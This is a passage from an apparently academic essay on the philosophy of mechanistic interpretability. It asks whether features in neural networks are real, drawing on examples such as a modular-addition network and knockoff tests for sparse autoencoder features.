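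Egeland agrees that researchers should state their level of analysis, but wants them also to say which of Fodor's properties they mean and to derive predictions. For example, he says theories of general intelligence and theories of separate intelligences may disagree about whether scores on different tests should correlate. That test is weaker than it seems, since simulated minds with many independent processes also produced positive correlations. His broader point stands, because stating the level doesn't settle the dispute about the short-term store. "I kept the number in mind" and "cells near the junction stayed active" are claims at different levels and can both be true, but researchers can still disagree within the functional level about whether a mechanism stores sounds or passes them from hearing to speech.

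### Whether features in neural networks are real

Philosophers and interpretability researchers have recently asked the same questions about features. Part of the difficulty is that the word "feature" has several meanings. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds four: a single neuron, a direction in the space of activations, an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and a component of a circuit. It attributes the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

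"Feature" can also mean a property of the input, such as a curve in a picture. *what the hell is a representation anyway*, a blog post, recommends philosophers' distinction between a vehicle and its content. The ink on a page is a vehicle, and the meaning of the words is its content. Ablation can show that a network uses a vehicle without showing what its content is. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) asks, for example, whether language models represent causal facts about the world or only patterns among words.

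Labels can hide this gap. Suppose a researcher labels an entry "deception" after reading the passages where it fires. As Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* points out, she cannot use those passages to confirm the label, because she derived it from them. She needs another method, such as an intervention, that predicts the same concept before she looks at the activations.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says a good explanation of a network must refer to real things, but acknowledges that there may be no clear test for whether a feature is real. It relies instead on a version of the no-miracles argument, which Hilary Putnam made famous: the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. By analogy, if an explanation in terms of features keeps predicting what a network does, the features probably exist.

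This argument has two weaknesses. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), changing a model's activations along a feature can work well on some inputs but fail or have unintended effects on others. An explanation can also predict the output correctly and still be wrong about how the network produces it.

A small network that adds numbers as on a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2, illustrates this. *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes how its author's understanding of one part of the network changed. He and his colleagues first checked every possible input and concluded that this part multiplies pairs of numbers, without explaining how. He later guessed that it uses the identity

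xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4.

With 3 and 5, this gives 16 − 1 = 15. Later work found that the network was approximating an integral whose value happens to give the right answer, rather than doing either of these things as such. Multiplication described the results well, but a researcher who looked for the part that computes (x + y)²/4 would not have found it.

Dennett's criterion allows for features of this kind. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues that grammar can be a real pattern in a mind or a network even if no dedicated circuit corresponds to it. Two of its critics, Nefdt and Ladyman, ask whether such patterns are in the language or in the head. Another, Millière, expects interpretability research to reveal more about how networks solve linguistic tasks. The reply expresses some of the same hopes, but also doubt that there will be clear answers about which algorithms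 are the real ones. A real pattern may be enough to predict a network's answers, but changing one ability without disturbing others also requires knowing which parts the network uses.

Calling a module "real" can also suggest more than a statistical test shows. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes sorting entries with knockoffs, a general technique that gives each variable an artificial copy with the same correlations but no information of its own about the outcome. A variable passes if it predicts the outcome clearly better than its copy. This limits the share of false discoveries, but a merged entry such as "elephant, starts with E" could predict the outcome very well, so passing would not show that the network treats the entry as a unit.

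These questions affect what philosophers can infer from features. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, hold that a model gains conceptual understanding when it forms features as directions in its activations. Those directions are evidence of understanding only if they are part of the model and not artifacts of the tool used to find them. Grindrod (2026) considers whether features threaten holism, the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to all other words. Although features seem to break meanings into separate parts, he argues that holism survives provided that the features are countable. But researchers choose the number of dictionary entries before they train a sparse autoencoder, so counting the entries does not reveal how many features the model has.
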